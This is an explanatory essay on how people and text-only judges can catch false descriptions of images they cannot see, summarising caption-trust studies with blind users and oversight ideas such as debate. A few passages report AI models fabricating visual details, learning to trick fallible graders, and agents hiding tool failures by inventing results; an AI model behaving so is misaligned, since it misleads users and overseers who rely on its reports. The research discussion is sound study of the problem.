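# Catching false descriptions of evidence the judge cannot see

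## The problem of judging what one cannot see

A blind guest photographs a bottle in a bathroom and asks a phone app what it is. The app identifies it as shampoo, but the bottle holds a cleaning product. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, give this as an example of the errors image-describing AI makes. The question is an everyday one. A speaker in the Canadian parliamentary record on openparliament.ca recalls using the Seeing AI app in a hotel room to find out whether something was shampoo or body lotion.

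The guest is a modality-blind judge, meaning a person or model that must rule on a perceptual claim without access to the kind of evidence (here a picture) that would settle it. The describer is the person or model that has the picture and reports on it. In many current apps the describer is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, but it can also be a friend or a stranger on a video call. The judge can be a model too. In some experiments on the oversight of AI, a language model that handles only text decides which of two accounts of an image is right.

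### Fabrication, misinterpretation and omission

Chen and colleagues sort errors in image descriptions by type. A model may fabricate something, such as a family picture in an empty frame. It may misinterpret something that is there, such as by reading "6mg" as "8mg". Or it may omit something that matters, such as the warning on a medicine label. The shampoo answer is a misinterpretation because there really was a bottle.

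Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. A misinterpretation is usually close to the truth, so it sounds plausible. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, one of whom had an app identify canned pears as canned peaches, in a household where the husband is very allergic to peaches. Both are canned fruit, so nothing about the answer would sound odd. An omission contains no false sentence for the judge to catch, while a fabrication has some chance of clashing with the surroundings. Respondents reported missing information as their most frequent problem with product captions and completely made-up captions as their least frequent (averages of 3.82 and 2.66 on a scale from 1, never, to 6, very frequently). That ranking covers only the errors they noticed, so it leaves out any fabrications that went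 undiscovered.

Fabrication is most extreme when there is no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about pictures but left the pictures out. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The paper distinguishes this "mirage", in which the whole premise is false, from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a task it has otherwise understood. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives a closely parallel example in *Experts* (2001). A man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A modality-blind judge is in the same position but cannot look to check whether the speaker can see.

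It is harder to say whether such a describer is lying. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, and treats factual hallucination separately. In one test, OpenAI asked questions about charts after removing the images, and classed 87% of o3's answers as deceptive, compared with 9% for the newer gpt-5-thinking. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) explains the same behaviour without any intent to mislead. Standard training scores a model on its answers, so the model loses very little by ignoring the image when the question already makes the answer predictable. The training data also contain no examples with missing images, so the model is never taught to decline. On this account, it behaves as though it had filled in the image that usually accompanies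 such a question.

The describer's motive matters little in a single case, because an honest mistake does as much harm as a lie. It matters over many cases, because a describer that gains by being believed can learn which signs of error the judge looks for and stop leaving them, while an honest describer does nothing to hide its errors. The describer can learn this without planning to deceive. OpenAI notes that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders during reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

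### What the judge still has to go on

A cue is anything the judge can observe that might separate true descriptions from false ones. Some cues are in the description itself, such as hedges like "possibly", the amount of detail, and fluency. Goldman, writing about laypeople who must choose between rival experts, grants that a quick, smooth reply may be a sign of mastery, but he thinks it is a weak one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound fluent without having the knowledge. Internal consistency is another cue. A description that puts the lamp to the left of the bed and later to the right of it must be wrong somewhere, but a consistent description may still be false, because a consistent story is easy to make up.

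A judge can also check a description for congruence, meaning its fit with what the judge already knows from context. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they check apps that describe their surroundings. One used an app in a familiar bar and dismissed the result because it listed brands that the bar did not sell. Another, a school employee, doubted a description of the staff room that included a vending machine, because none of the schools where this person had worked had one in the staff lounge. A colleague confirmed that the machine was there. Relying on congruence can lead a judge to doubt a true description that is surprising or accept a false one that is plausible.

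The judge can also ask someone else. Agreement between describers is reassuring and disagreement is a warning, though disagreement doesn't always show which description is right. One interviewee ran a photo of a room through two apps and was left wondering whether an object was a clock or a hat. The judge can also consider a describer's record, which Goldman suspects may be the best cue available to a layperson. He points out that a judge who could not check a claim when it was made may be able to check it later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can confirm it on the day. Blind users can test an app sooner by trying it on things they already know, though its record on printed labels may be a poor guide to how it handles colours or faces.

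Other senses offer a better check because they are independent of the describer and do not share its sources of error. When an app identified one interviewee's purchase as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", the feel of the cellophane-wrapped package was enough to identify it as corn on the cob. But touch cannot check a description of a photograph on social media, and it does little to distinguish two cans of the same size.

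Finally, the judge can question the describer. The answers are not independent of the original description, but each one could reveal an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues report that Google's Gemini model answered that some clothes "don't really match" when asked whether they matched, but called the same clothes a fairly ordinary casual outfit when asked whether they went well together.

### When a cue carries information

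A cue helps only if it turns up at different rates with true and with false claims. The rule for using it is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds that the claim is false after the cue = odds before × (rate of the cue among false claims ÷ rate of the cue among true claims)

The odds that a claim is false are the chance that it is false divided by the chance that it is true. In an invented example, a describer makes 1,000 claims, 20% of them false, and hedges 30% of its false claims and 10% of its true ones.

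| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 60 | 80 |
| Without a hedge | 140 | 720 |

The odds that a claim is false start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A hedge multiplies them by 30 ÷ 10 = 3, which gives 0.75, or a chance of about 43%. This matches the table, where 60 of the 140 hedged claims are false. Without a hedge, the chance falls only to about 16%. Suppose that rich detail accompanies 60% of the false claims and 60% of the true ones. The ratio is then 1, so the chance that a claim is false stays at 20%, however impressive the detail is.

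A hedged claim is still more likely to be true than false, so a judge who rejected every hedged claim would be right less often (780 times in 1,000) than one who believed every claim (800 times). A hedge is a reason to check, and a stronger one when errors are more common to begin with. The best model that Garg and colleagues tested identified products correctly in 98% of good photographs taken by blind people and 75% of poor ones. The invented hedge would raise the chance of error from 2% to about 6% for a good photograph and from 25% to 50% for a poor one. The photographer often cannot tell whether a photograph is good or poor.

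The same arithmetic gives the value of a second opinion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another describer repeats 90% of the first one's true claims and 10% of its false ones. Agreement then cuts the chance that a claim is false from 20% to under 3%, and disagreement raises it to 69%. But if the other describer repeats 90% of the false claims too, its agreement leaves the chance at 20%. Goldman gives a general proof that, once one source has asserted a claim, a concurring source adds support only if it is more likely to concur when the claim is true than when it is false. His example of a source that fails this test is the devoted follower of a guru, and a second app built on the same model might well fail it too. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For image descriptions,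 the practical issue is how often two describers make the same mistake about the same picture, which researchers can count.

### Misses, false alarms and overtrust

A miss is a false claim that the judge accepts, as when a guest who cannot read the label is told that a cleaning product is shampoo and washes their hair with it. A false alarm is a true claim that the judge rejects, as when the guest is correctly told that a bottle contains shampoo but doesn't believe it and leaves the bottle on the shelf. Overtrust means believing a describer more often than its accuracy warrants.

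Making an overtrusting judge more suspicious does not necessarily make the judge better at telling true claims from false ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, a judge who has no useful cue and rejects 10% of claims at random misses 180 false claims and raises 80 false alarms. If the judge then reads an article about AI errors and starts rejecting 40%, still at random, misses fall to 120 but false alarms rise to 320. Of the claims the judge accepts, 20% are false, just as before. An experiment that counted only the errors caught would wrongly record an improvement in the judge's ability.

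Extra suspicion can still be sensible, for example when accepting a false claim could cause an allergic reaction and rejecting a true one only means calling a neighbour. But suspicion alone does not make the accepted claims more reliable. That requires a cue that differs between true and false claims, or an independent check.

Research on lying suggests that good cues may be scarce. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies with 24,483 judges who had no special aids or training. They correctly classed 47% of lies as lies and 61% of truths as truths, a miss rate of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. By the formula, a verdict of "lie" from such a judge would raise a 20% chance of falsity to only about 23%. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), another meta-analysis, gives two possible reasons for such errors. People may rely on the wrong cues, or there may be few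 valid cues to find. The same two explanations are possible when a judge fails to catch false image descriptions. Training can help a judge who attends to the wrong things, but if a false description looks like a true one, only further evidence will help.

### Oversight, debate and consultancy

People who oversee AI systems often have to judge descriptions of evidence they have not seen. Ahmed and colleagues point out that whoever checks a model's radiology report or invoice entry, if anyone does, typically did not see the image the model saw. The same problem arises with other kinds of evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes automated evaluators that read only the text in front of them, without the files, database records or screen contents that would settle the question, and so fall back on their prior beliefs. This is a practical risk. In the tests reported in *Are Your Agents Upward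 Deceivers?* (2025), AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that met obstacles such as broken tools typically guessed or fabricated results without reporting the failure.

One remedy is to let the judge fetch the missing evidence. Where that is not possible, one proposal is debate, in which two informed parties argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides. The hope is that an opponent who can see the picture will expose an error that the judge would not have found alone. If one describer calls the bottle shampoo and the other reports a hazard symbol on the label, the guest at least knows that something needs checking. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one informed party argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions.

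Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, built such a debate with two vision-language models and a text-only judge. Each model defends its original answer, so the two debate only their disagreement set, the questions they answered differently. If both had mistaken the cleaning product for shampoo, there would have been no debate. Adhikari and Lapata call a debating model "deceptive" if it convinces the judge more often than it is right. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and in effect it measures how much the judge overtrusts that model.

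In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges' confidence matched their accuracy better under debate than under consultancy, but it was still too high when they were almost certain. Images add another difficulty. In earlier debates about long texts, debaters could show the judge passages from the text itself, but a text-only judge of an image gets only a description from each side, and either description may be false.

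## Blind Twitter users who explained away wrong captions

A judge in a debate can compare two accounts, but a blind person using Twitter (now X) in 2016 had at most one account of any picture, and usually none, because few people described the images they posted. Captioning software could fill the gap, but its developers had mostly tested it on sighted people, who rated each caption while looking at the picture. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) studied readers who had only the caption. The captioner they used is long obsolete, but its mistakes were so glaring that the study is still one of the clearest records of how people come to believe a wrong description.

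### Six readers and fourteen tweets

In the first part of the study, researchers held hour-long sessions with six people, aged 24 to 57, who were blind or had minimal light perception. All used Twitter on their phones with a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. Each went through an account that the researchers had filled with 14 tweets on news, politics, jokes and celebrities. Every tweet had a picture with a caption from Microsoft's image-recognition service. Six of the captions were mostly accurate and complete, four were correct but left out something important, and four were completely wrong.

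The researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the captions, that some would be wrong, and that openings such as "I'm 98% sure that's…" showed how confident the algorithm was. The participants then thought aloud as they read. The researchers waited until afterwards to reveal what some of the badly captioned pictures showed.

In one tweet, Hillary Clinton, then running for US president, urged her followers to prove wrong those who thought "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage in front of a crowd. The caption began with a disclaimer that it was "not really confident", then described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. A 56-year-old participant said this would make more sense if the skateboarder were an older man. She had seen people in their nineties do amazing things, so an old man on a skateboard would be a good answer to people with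 that gloomy view.

Another tweet, from the New York Times, read "Why isn't Italy kinder to gays?" Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with an arm around the other. The caption, again "not really confident", described a person holding a tennis racquet. One man guessed that the player might be gay. Another couldn't see how the caption related to the tweet, but he assumed the linked article would explain the connection and became more curious about it.

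All three noticed that the caption didn't fit the tweet. They explained the mismatch away by adding an explanatory fact of their own, or trusting that one existed, instead of doubting the caption.

The participants were sceptical of captions in principle. The youngest, a software developer, said he tended to trust captions that made sense and doubt those that didn't. The woman who imagined the older skateboarder said she trusted the captions only 50% and never retweeted a photo until her daughter had looked at it. But she also said she would probably have retweeted the Clinton picture as a photo of a skateboarder, and that her friends would have scolded her for posting about politics. MacLeod and colleagues present this as a gap between what people say and what they do. The retweet is weak evidence for that because it was hypothetical, and she seems to have been talking after she knew what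 the picture showed. The invented stories are better evidence because the participants produced them on the spot, soon after the warnings.

### Why the wrong captions survived

The oldest participant said she had to trust the captions because she had no "form of reference", and that she would change her mind only if a sighted person beside her said the caption was wrong. A warning doesn't help with this, because it doesn't tell her which captions are false.

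The stories have a different and fairly sensible source. Pictures on Twitter are often jokes or oblique comments, so an odd picture is not very surprising. Captions also leave things out. Four of the 14 were correct but incomplete, and for those, readers were right to supply the missing detail. But readers can make almost any caption seem plausible by adding details. They can nearly always imagine a skateboarder or tennis player who suits the tweet, so finding one easily is not evidence that the caption is true.

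Participants also underestimated how wrong the captioner could be. Before he learned that the New York Times picture showed a pair of statues, one man said he would understand if the tennis racquet turned out to be a badminton racquet or a beach ball, which are mistakes a person with blurred vision might make. The software developer was shaken to hear that a caption could be "THAT wrong", but he still preferred more information with some errors to less information without them.

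Participants mostly dismissed the disclaimers they heard. One laughed at a caption worded as only *thinking* that a plate held pasta and broccoli. Another called the confidence levels the least useful information he had received, because most people would understand that a computer had written the captions. He took them as a general reminder that software makes mistakes, but they were meant to separate less reliable captions from more reliable ones, as they did with the skateboard and the tennis racquet.

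In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants who encountered low-stakes errors in descriptions of their own photographs often blamed their lighting or how they had aimed the camera, rather than the model. Like the story of the older skateboarder, this explains the problem without making the describer seem less reliable.

### One hundred readers and four wordings

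The second part was an online experiment on whether better wording could make people more doubtful of captions that didn't fit. The 100 participants were visually impaired Twitter users in the United States. Only 21% had been impaired since birth. After another warning about errors, each participant read the same ten tweets and captions in random order.

MacLeod and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the captions, which differed in how they expressed the software's confidence. A caption with a score of 80% might begin "There's an 80% chance that's…" or "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong". In the versions without numbers, the same caption began "I'm really confident" or "There's a small chance I could be wrong". The researchers chose four captions that fitted their tweets well, four that clashed with them and two in between.

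| Subject of the tweet | Caption | What the picture showed | Confidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos from national parks | A bear swimming | Two otters floating | 25% | High |
| Feeling like an intruder in one's own kitchen | A cat on a counter | Three cats on counters | 80% | High |
| "Disrespectful" sandwiches | A close-up of a sandwich | Two very meagre sandwiches | 52% | High |
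| Summer food for special diets | A plate of food with broccoli | Pasta with pesto and basil | 94% | High |
| A Pokémon joke | A cat on a couch | A cat on a couch | 99% | Medium |
| Predicting political events | A table with plates of food and Donald Trump | A laid table with a picture of Trump's head on it | 99% | Medium |
| Clinton on America's best days | A man on a skateboard at night | Clinton walking onto a stage | 23% | Low |
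| Italy and gay people | A person with a tennis racquet | Two statues of David | 10% | Low |
| A bank robber who abandoned his pants | A person on a surfboard in a skate park | The text of a poem | 5% | Low |
| An alligator on a golf course | A horse on a green field | An alligator on a golf course | 98% | Low |

Six of these ten captions named something that was not in the picture, yet people rated their overall trust in the captions at 3.9 out of 5 on average. Trust was about the same whichever wording people had seen.

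The researchers found differences in trust only when they looked at particular kinds of caption, and those differences were small. On a three-point scale, captions that fitted their tweets averaged 2.0 and captions that clashed averaged 1.9. High-confidence captions averaged 2.0 and low-confidence ones 1.96. For the clashing captions, people who had read the negative wording ("chance I'm wrong") averaged 1.8, and those who had read the positive wording averaged 2.0. Giving the confidence in numbers rather than words made no significant difference.

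Negative wording had the largest effect of these, but the effect was still slight. The published test statistic implies that a random rating from the positive-wording group would be higher than one from the negative-wording group about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. All the clashing captions were wrong, yet people who read the negative wording still rated them near the middle of the scale on average.

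The pattern of the effect is more encouraging than its size. Negative wording lowered trust only in the captions that clashed with their tweets, so it didn't just make people suspicious of everything. It seems to have nudged them towards checking whether a caption fitted its tweet, a cue they already had. But the swimming bear and broccoli captions fitted their tweets and were still wrong, so this check would not have caught them. Negative wording even raised people's ratings of how much the fitting captions helped them understand the image, from 3.8 to 4.0 on a five-point scale.

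A reader who rejected the four clashing captions and believed the rest would have caught four of the six errors without rejecting any true captions. Congruence is unlikely to work as well on an ordinary Twitter feed, because the researchers picked these tweets as extreme cases and included no true caption that clashed badly with its tweet. The closest was the caption about the dinner table with Donald Trump on it.

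### A 98% chance of a horse

The alligator tweet shows that rewording a caption cannot convey more doubt than the software reports. The sports network ESPN had written that a massive gator had interrupted a round of golf, but the caption gave a 98% chance that the picture showed a horse. With that confidence put into words, the positive version read "I'm absolutely sure" and the negative one "There's no way I'm wrong about this", so both expressed almost no doubt.

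The score came from a model that could be wrong. *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2016) describes a captioner of this kind built by Microsoft researchers. According to the published version, it was part of the Microsoft service that supplied the Twitter captions. The researchers collected about 2,500 captions that people had rated excellent, good, bad or embarrassing, and used them to train a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, to score new captions. Its inputs included numerical summaries of the picture and the caption, a measure of how well the two matched, and the caption's length.

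Better captions tended to get higher confidence scores. On a test set of Instagram photos, excellent captions averaged 0.59, good ones 0.51, bad ones 0.26 and embarrassing ones 0.20. But the scores within each group had standard deviations of around 0.2. If they roughly followed a bell curve, a bad caption would outscore a good one about one time in five. Without the confidence filter, people rated 68% of the captions for these photos bad or embarrassing.

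A difference in averages also doesn't justify reading a score of 0.98 as "a 98% chance". That reading would be correct only if captions with that score were right 98% of the time, which requires a separate test. Among the ten tweets in the experiment, the four captions with the lowest scores were all wrong, but so were two of the four with the highest. The researchers chose these tweets for their extreme scores, so the results don't show how often the captioner produced wrong captions with high scores. They do show that readers still needed to question a caption with a high score.

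The captioner's training also helps explain why its errors were so strange. Tran and colleagues trained the parts that composed and ranked captions on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. These include bears, broccoli, skateboards, surfboards, tennis racquets and horses, but not otters, alligators or statues. A captioner trained this way will tend to describe an unfamiliar picture in terms of objects from its training, even if a person would see no resemblance. Someone who knew this might have treated a skateboard in a political tweet as a typical mistake, but the participants had no way of knowing it.

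### What the ratings measured

The interviews show people explaining mismatches away, but there were only six participants. The experiment had many more but did not record any explanations. MacLeod and colleagues see it as confirming the interviews on a larger scale. Its results fit the interviews, but people who didn't care what was in the pictures might have given similar ratings.

The experiment also did not ask directly whether people believed each caption. The three-point trust score came from a question about which images they wanted to know more about and why, with trust or distrust of the caption among the reasons they could choose. That makes it impossible to count misses and false alarms. The helpfulness ratings don't measure belief either, because a caption can seem helpful for other reasons. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues,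 2022), 16 blind and low-vision people rated descriptions of images in Wikipedia articles. A description's relevance to the article predicted its overall rating about as strongly as how easy it made the image to imagine. A caption that mentioned a bear in a tweet about wildlife may likewise have scored well partly because it was on topic.

The researchers decided for themselves which captions fitted and which clashed. Three of the four clashing captions also had confidence scores of 23% or less, while only one fitting caption scored that low or close to it. People may therefore have marked down the clashing captions because the software presented them as uncertain.

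The positive and negative wordings were not equally strong either. In the versions without numbers, a caption scoring 25% or less began "I'm only sort of confident" in the positive wording and "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is" in the negative. The negative wording expresses far more doubt, and it applied to three of the four clashing captions. Some of the apparent benefit of negative wording may therefore come from admitting ignorance plainly. The numerical versions were better matched, apart from a slip in the Clinton caption, which gave a 23% chance of being right in one version and a 67% chance of being wrong in the other.

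Finally, the reported effect sizes imply that the analysis treated each person's ratings of four clashing tweets as separate observations, making 400 in all. This overstates the evidence, because ratings from one person tend to resemble each other. In the worst case, where each person gave all four tweets the same rating, the test statistic for wording would fall from 3.37 to about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The correct value is probably between the two. The effect of negative wording is a reasonable hypothesis with some support, but the evidence is too weak for a designer to count on it to protect anyone.

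### Later evidence on doubt and fit

Overall trust in the study was the same for every wording, although *CANVAS* (2026), a test of AI descriptions of artworks, cites it as showing that blind and low-vision people place too much trust in captions phrased with certainty. *CANVAS* also suggests that how a describer phrases doubt now matters less than whether it expresses any. Three more recent models each described 50 artworks, and only 8% to 10% of their descriptions contained a word such as "seems" or "appears". The computer scientist Anders Søgaard, interviewed in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), reported that the 13 models his team tested gave their most confident answers to the hardest questions.

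Diary studies, in which blind people report on an app as they use it in daily life, give a more hopeful picture of trust. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), the accuracy of a description strongly predicted how far the user trusted it, which is some evidence against the idea that blind users believe whatever they hear. One likely reason for the difference is that people often point such apps at things they can touch or already know something about, while a stranger's photo on Twitter comes with only the text beside it. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a related finding that blind people who used ImageExplorer, a system for exploring the layers of an image by touch, became more sceptical of AI errors than people who read captions.

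The describers have improved too. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy in describing users' photos, and users trusted it more than an older captioner. But average trust ratings are hard to compare across studies. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), users rated their trust in a modern describer at 3.75 out of 5, slightly lower than the Twitter users had rated theirs in a captioner that was wrong about most of its pictures.

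Congruence between a description and the text around a picture has become a harder cue to use, because a describer can now read that text. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) presents a tool that gives a vision-language model both the image and relevant text from the web page. Twelve blind and low-vision people looked through each page and then rated two descriptions of its image, one written using the page's text and one without it. They rated the descriptions that used the page's text as more plausible, by 3.75 to 3.27 on a five-point scale, although both kinds contained similar proportions of accurate sentences. One participant said he trusted a description more when it repeated details from the page.

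If a describer has read the page, a description that repeats the page is poor evidence of what the picture shows. The researchers warn that errors drawn from a page may be more believable. The 2016 captioner worked from the picture alone, so its mistakes often clashed with the tweet. A describer that had read ESPN's tweet would be unlikely to report a horse, but it might well report an alligator even if the alligator had left before someone took the photograph.

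## Questioning a human describer

The oldest participant in the Twitter study said that only a sighted person beside her could persuade her that a caption was wrong. Salisbury, Kamar and Morris (2017) tested how much such a person can help in *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text*. Many of their participants read a caption for a picture they could not see and then questioned someone who could see it. The person answering had no reason to mislead them, so the experiment shows how much questioning helps when the describer is honest and the judge has already been given a false description.

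### Eight minutes with a sighted assistant

The researchers used 85 tweets with pictures, which MacLeod and colleagues had collected. They recruited 235 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paired them. Both members of a pair read the tweet, but only one, the sighted assistant, saw the picture. The other played a blind user. In a third of the conversations, both also read a caption from Microsoft's captioning software. In another third, they read a version of that caption that a different worker, looking at the picture, had corrected for five cents. In the rest, they had no caption.

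The worker without the picture rated the caption, if there was one, and then asked questions in a chat box. The assistant had instructions to answer sensibly but not to write a complete description. When the questioner had asked enough, they wrote their own description of the picture. The researchers then showed them the picture and asked them to rate both the caption and their own description. Each tweet went through all three versions once, which produced 255 conversations and more than 2,700 messages. Conversations averaged eight minutes.

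People rated their own descriptions more generously than others did, so the more useful ratings came from workers who had not taken part in the conversations. These workers read a tweet with one caption or description and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that visually impaired people would find that text helpful. Then they saw the picture and rated the text again. A lower second rating meant that the text had seemed better than it was.

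| What the outside raters read | Before seeing the picture | After seeing it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine caption | 2.91 | 1.85 | −1.06 |
| Human-corrected caption | 3.63 | 3.74 | +0.11 |
| Description after a conversation with no caption | 3.70 | 3.65 | −0.05 |
| Description after a conversation that began with a machine caption | 3.92 | 3.64 | −0.28 |
| Description after a conversation that began with a corrected caption | 3.81 | 3.83 | +0.02 |
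| Description written from answers to eight fixed questions | 3.42 | 4.10 | +0.68 |

Conversation helped a great deal. People who started from a machine caption wrote descriptions that scored 3.64 once the raters had seen the picture, compared with 1.85 for the captions themselves. But the scores for those descriptions still fell by 0.28 points when the raters saw the picture, while scores for descriptions that began from corrected captions held steady, a statistically significant difference. The raters had never read the original captions, so whatever misled them was in the descriptions that people wrote after questioning an honest assistant.

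*Evaluating and Complementing Vision-to-Language Technology for People who are Blind*, a 2018 summary of the work by the same researchers, concludes that bad captions often damage understanding so much that a conversation with a sighted person cannot fully repair it. The ratings support a narrower claim. Once the raters had seen the pictures, they judged the descriptions that began from a machine caption to be about as good as those that began from nothing, although the former had sounded more convincing beforehand. The 2017 paper also argues that no caption is often better than a wrong one, but its significant comparisons were with human-corrected captions, not with the conversations that had no caption. However, the averages include any tweets that the software captioned well, so they may understate the harm from badly wrong captions.

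Before they saw the pictures, the raters liked the descriptions developed from machine captions best and the ones written from fixed questions least. After seeing them, they rated the fixed-question descriptions highest and the caption-based ones level with the weakest of the others. The gaps are modest, but a modality-blind judge who chose between the four kinds of description by how helpful they sounded would have chosen badly.

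### How a caption shapes the questions

Anchoring is the tendency for a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. Salisbury and colleagues suggest that it worked here by limiting what people asked, since those who trusted a wrong caption could not frame the questions that would have corrected it.

The caption that described Clinton's walk onstage as a skateboard trick shows how this could happen. Suppose someone who has read the caption asks whether anybody is watching, and an honest assistant replies that there is a big crowd. The answer is true, but it fits a skateboarder as well as a politician, so it barely changes the odds that the caption is false. Asking what the person is doing would expose the mistake at once, but people seldom ask about what they think they already know. Some questions would expose it by luck. For example, if asked about the trick, the assistant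 would have to reply that there is no skateboard.

The researchers sorted 429 of the questions by type. The most common were requests for more detail (16%) and questions about where the scene was (15%). Only 7%, or about 30 questions, checked whether the caption was right. This figure doesn't show how often people questioned the machine captions, because all 429 questions came from conversations that began with human-corrected captions. The researchers chose those conversations because the people in them started with a better understanding and were likely to ask more informative questions, but these people also had less to correct. Questions that aren't deliberate checks can also reveal errors, such as those about who is in the picture (9%) or what is happening (8%). A test of the proposed mechanism would have to compare the questions people ask after true captions with those they ask after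 false ones.

The fixed questions give it some indirect support. The researchers used the conversations to write eight standard questions, such as who or what the main subjects are, what they are doing, where the scene is, and whether the tweet is meant to be funny. Three workers who could see the picture answered each question. Other workers, who could not see it, wrote descriptions from the answers, and these were significantly better than those from any other method. With a fixed list, the judge asks what the subjects are doing even when he feels sure of the answer. But this method also used far more people. The workers voted on whether each question was worth asking, and the researchers kept the longest answer, so the descriptions may have been better because the writers had better information.

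The five-cent corrections did surprisingly well. After the picture appeared, they scored 3.74, which was not significantly different from the scores of descriptions that people wrote after conversations with no caption or a corrected one. A sighted person who compares a caption with the picture can catch an error without waiting for the right question. The assistants in the conversations could also see both, but their instructions were to answer questions. Some of the damage that remained after the conversations may therefore come from the experiment's rules, since a friend would probably just say that the caption was wrong.

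### The check with blind participants

As far as the researchers knew, nearly all the "blind" users in the experiment were sighted people from whom they had withheld the picture. Few blind people work on crowdsourcing websites, because the sites are hard to use with a screen reader. One advantage of using sighted workers was that the researchers could show them the picture at the end and ask how well they had understood it. But sighted workers have much less practice than blind people at getting visual information out of others.

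The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with seven blind or visually impaired adults, aged 21 to 33. Each discussed three tweets, always starting from an uncorrected machine caption. A researcher acted as the assistant. The participants asked the same types of question as the sighted workers, in similar proportions. The outside raters scored the participants' descriptions 3.83 before seeing the pictures and 3.80 afterwards.

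So the ratings fell by only 0.03, rather than 0.28. Blind people may be better at questioning a describer, the researchers may have been better assistants than the crowd workers, or the difference may be chance, as there were only 21 conversations. The check is reasonable evidence that sighted workers ask about the right things, but it doesn't reproduce the finding that a bad caption still has an effect after a conversation.

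One participant, who had a tweet about a sunset, struggled to think of a question and felt he didn't need to know more. That is a sensible reaction to a caption that seems complete, but false captions can seem complete too.

### Crowds that disagree

Honest describers also make mistakes. VizWiz was a phone app that let blind people photograph something, ask a question aloud and hear replies from several crowd workers. Bigham, Jayant and colleagues (*VizWiz*, 2010) gave the app to 11 blind iPhone users, who asked 82 questions. The first reply was correct for 71 questions (87%), and every question got a correct answer within the first three replies.

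Only 55 of the photographs contained the answer, mostly because many of the others were too dark or blurry. For photographs without the answer, a reply counted as correct if it accurately explained why the worker couldn't answer, which is a generous but sensible standard. Users also had to work out which replies to believe. When one user asked what temperature an oven was set to, the first worker said it looked like 425 degrees but that the image was difficult to see, and the next two said 400 and 450. Another user asked about a can and heard "chickpeas", "beans" and "Goya Beans", which could all be true.

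Response time was also a weak cue to whether the photograph was good enough. Workers took an average of 106 seconds to answer when it was and 170 seconds when it was not. The times varied so widely within each group, with standard deviations of about 160 seconds, that a user could infer very little from a slow reply.

A larger set of answers shows how much people differ in describing the same photograph. For *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) collected ten new answers to each of 31,173 questions that blind people had asked through the app. For 73% of the questions, at least four of the ten people gave the same answer, word for word. One person's answers scored an average of 0.75 out of 1 against the other nine, on a measure that gives full credit for matching at least three of them.

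People's answers to a visual question often differ for reasons other than error, so disagreement doesn't show that people are wrong a quarter of the time. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, asked crowd workers why the answers differed for about 45,000 questions, two-thirds of them from VizWiz. Workers could choose more than one reason per question. They cited ambiguity in 81% of cases, as when someone asks "What is this?" about a photograph of several things. They cited different levels of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing", in 73%, and synonyms in 68%. They attributed only about 1% to spam, meaning an inadequate answer to a simple question.

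Different wording is a weak sign of error because true answers so often differ. The three oven temperatures contradict each other, so at most one can be right, but the three descriptions of the can are compatible. A judge who treated both cases as warnings would raise many false alarms.

People also guess. One of the reasons Bhattacharya and colleagues offered the workers was that the answer was not in the picture, so some replies were guesses. But Gurari and colleagues found that for 29% of the questions, at least half the workers declined to answer because the image was unsuitable or did not contain the answer. The instructions had told them they could decline. The AI models' confident descriptions of missing pictures show how useful declining is, but comparing the models with the workers isn't quite fair unless the models also have clear permission to decline.

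### Volunteers and trained agents

VizWiz allowed only one question per photograph, as *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* points out. Users in the first trial wanted more, and one said he needed more feedback from the person answering and would find a conversation while he handled the object much more useful. Two later services offer such conversations over live video. Be My Eyes connects blind callers to sighted volunteers, and Aira connects them to paid staff called agents.

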